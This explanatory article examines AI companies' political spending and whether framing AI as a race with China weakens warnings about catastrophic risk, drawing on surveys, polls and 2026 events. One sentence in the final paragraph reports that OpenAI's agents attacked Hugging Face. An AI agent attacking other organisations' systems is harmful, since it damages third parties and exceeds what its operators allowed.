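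Earle reports that Anthropic gave the campaign group Public First Action another $20 million in late July 2026. The spending has not gained Anthropic much obvious power so far. Groups linked to the company had supported Alex Bores with about $10 million, but he lost his race. Commercial interest explains quite well the details of what companies ask for, such as who pays and which competitors suffer. It explains less well why some companies started warning of extinction.

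### Does talk of China crowd out the shared danger?

Whatever the companies' motives, calls to beat China may weaken their warnings of catastrophe. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that the race story "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". In Abiri's account, this might happen because officials who see a choice as a matter of national survival stop comparing reasonable policies and ask only which one helps them win. An essay on the website of Tsinghua CISS, a research center at a Beijing university, warns that talk of a race deepens mistrust, and suggests managing risks separately from the competition over capabilities.

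Transformer describes an example from the spring of 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. Bessent used safety as an argument for American leadership. A few months later, though, he was arranging the incident channel with Beijing.

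There is little research on crowding out. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes the themes of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024. One is "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. The theme was present at hearings where witnesses also discussed catastrophe, but the analysis can't show that senators would have done more about catastrophe without it. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) compiles statements by officials of both countries on extreme risks and cooperation. It is a useful record of what they said, but it doesn't test what changed their minds.

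The closest thing to a test is a survey experiment from June 2018, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All the participants, who were members of the American public, read that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

- a national security official saying the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China
- Elon Musk warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war
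- Stephen Hawking giving a similar warning and calling for AI to serve all of humanity

The researchers then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that worsened the race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so support for one was almost unrelated to support for the other.

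Neither the nationalist article's call to race nor Hawking's appeal to common humanity did much to change support for military investment or for cooperation. Musk's warning of a common danger reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, so if anything it weakened support for racing.

That is evidence against crowding out, but it comes from ordinary Americans who read one article more than eight years ago. The article was about the danger of war, not of AI escaping control. Even the people who read no article had just heard about an arms race, so the experiment could not measure reactions when nobody mentions one. Officials might also react differently because they hear the message for years from people they work with.

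More recent polls suggest that voters care about both AI safety and American leadership, and the results depend heavily on the question. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* asked people to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10, without making them give anything up for it. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* made voters choose in April 2026, and most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

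*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar result from a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, whose members want protection from AI. In an older poll that TIME describes, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful approach to being first. But the AI Policy Institute, which favors caution, had defined the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people who chose it may have been worried about America's enemies. If the polls are roughly right, a company that presents safety as a way to beat China is adapting its message to officials more than to voters.

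Some people argue that the China message has helped safety by persuading officials to adopt measures they would otherwise have ignored. The best example is the government's AI testing office, which survived under Trump and was assigned to examine Chinese models. Nobody knows whether it would have survived without that assignment. Even if the argument is right, officials who accept testing as a defense against China have no reason to accept a rule that would slow American companies.

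September 2026 offered a rough test of whether safety still needed that help. Axios reported that within about a day and a half of Coxon's resignation, members of both parties were calling for action and Representative Ted Lieu had renewed his push for an AI kill switch. Ted Cruz, who had said at Altman's 2025 hearing that America had to beat China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said the country needed guardrails. Coxon had got their attention by warning that AI could end humanity, a danger that doesn't depend on a foreign enemy. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, which had already rattled Washington. The same warning might have achieved much less in March 2025, when the companies were deciding what to tell the White House.
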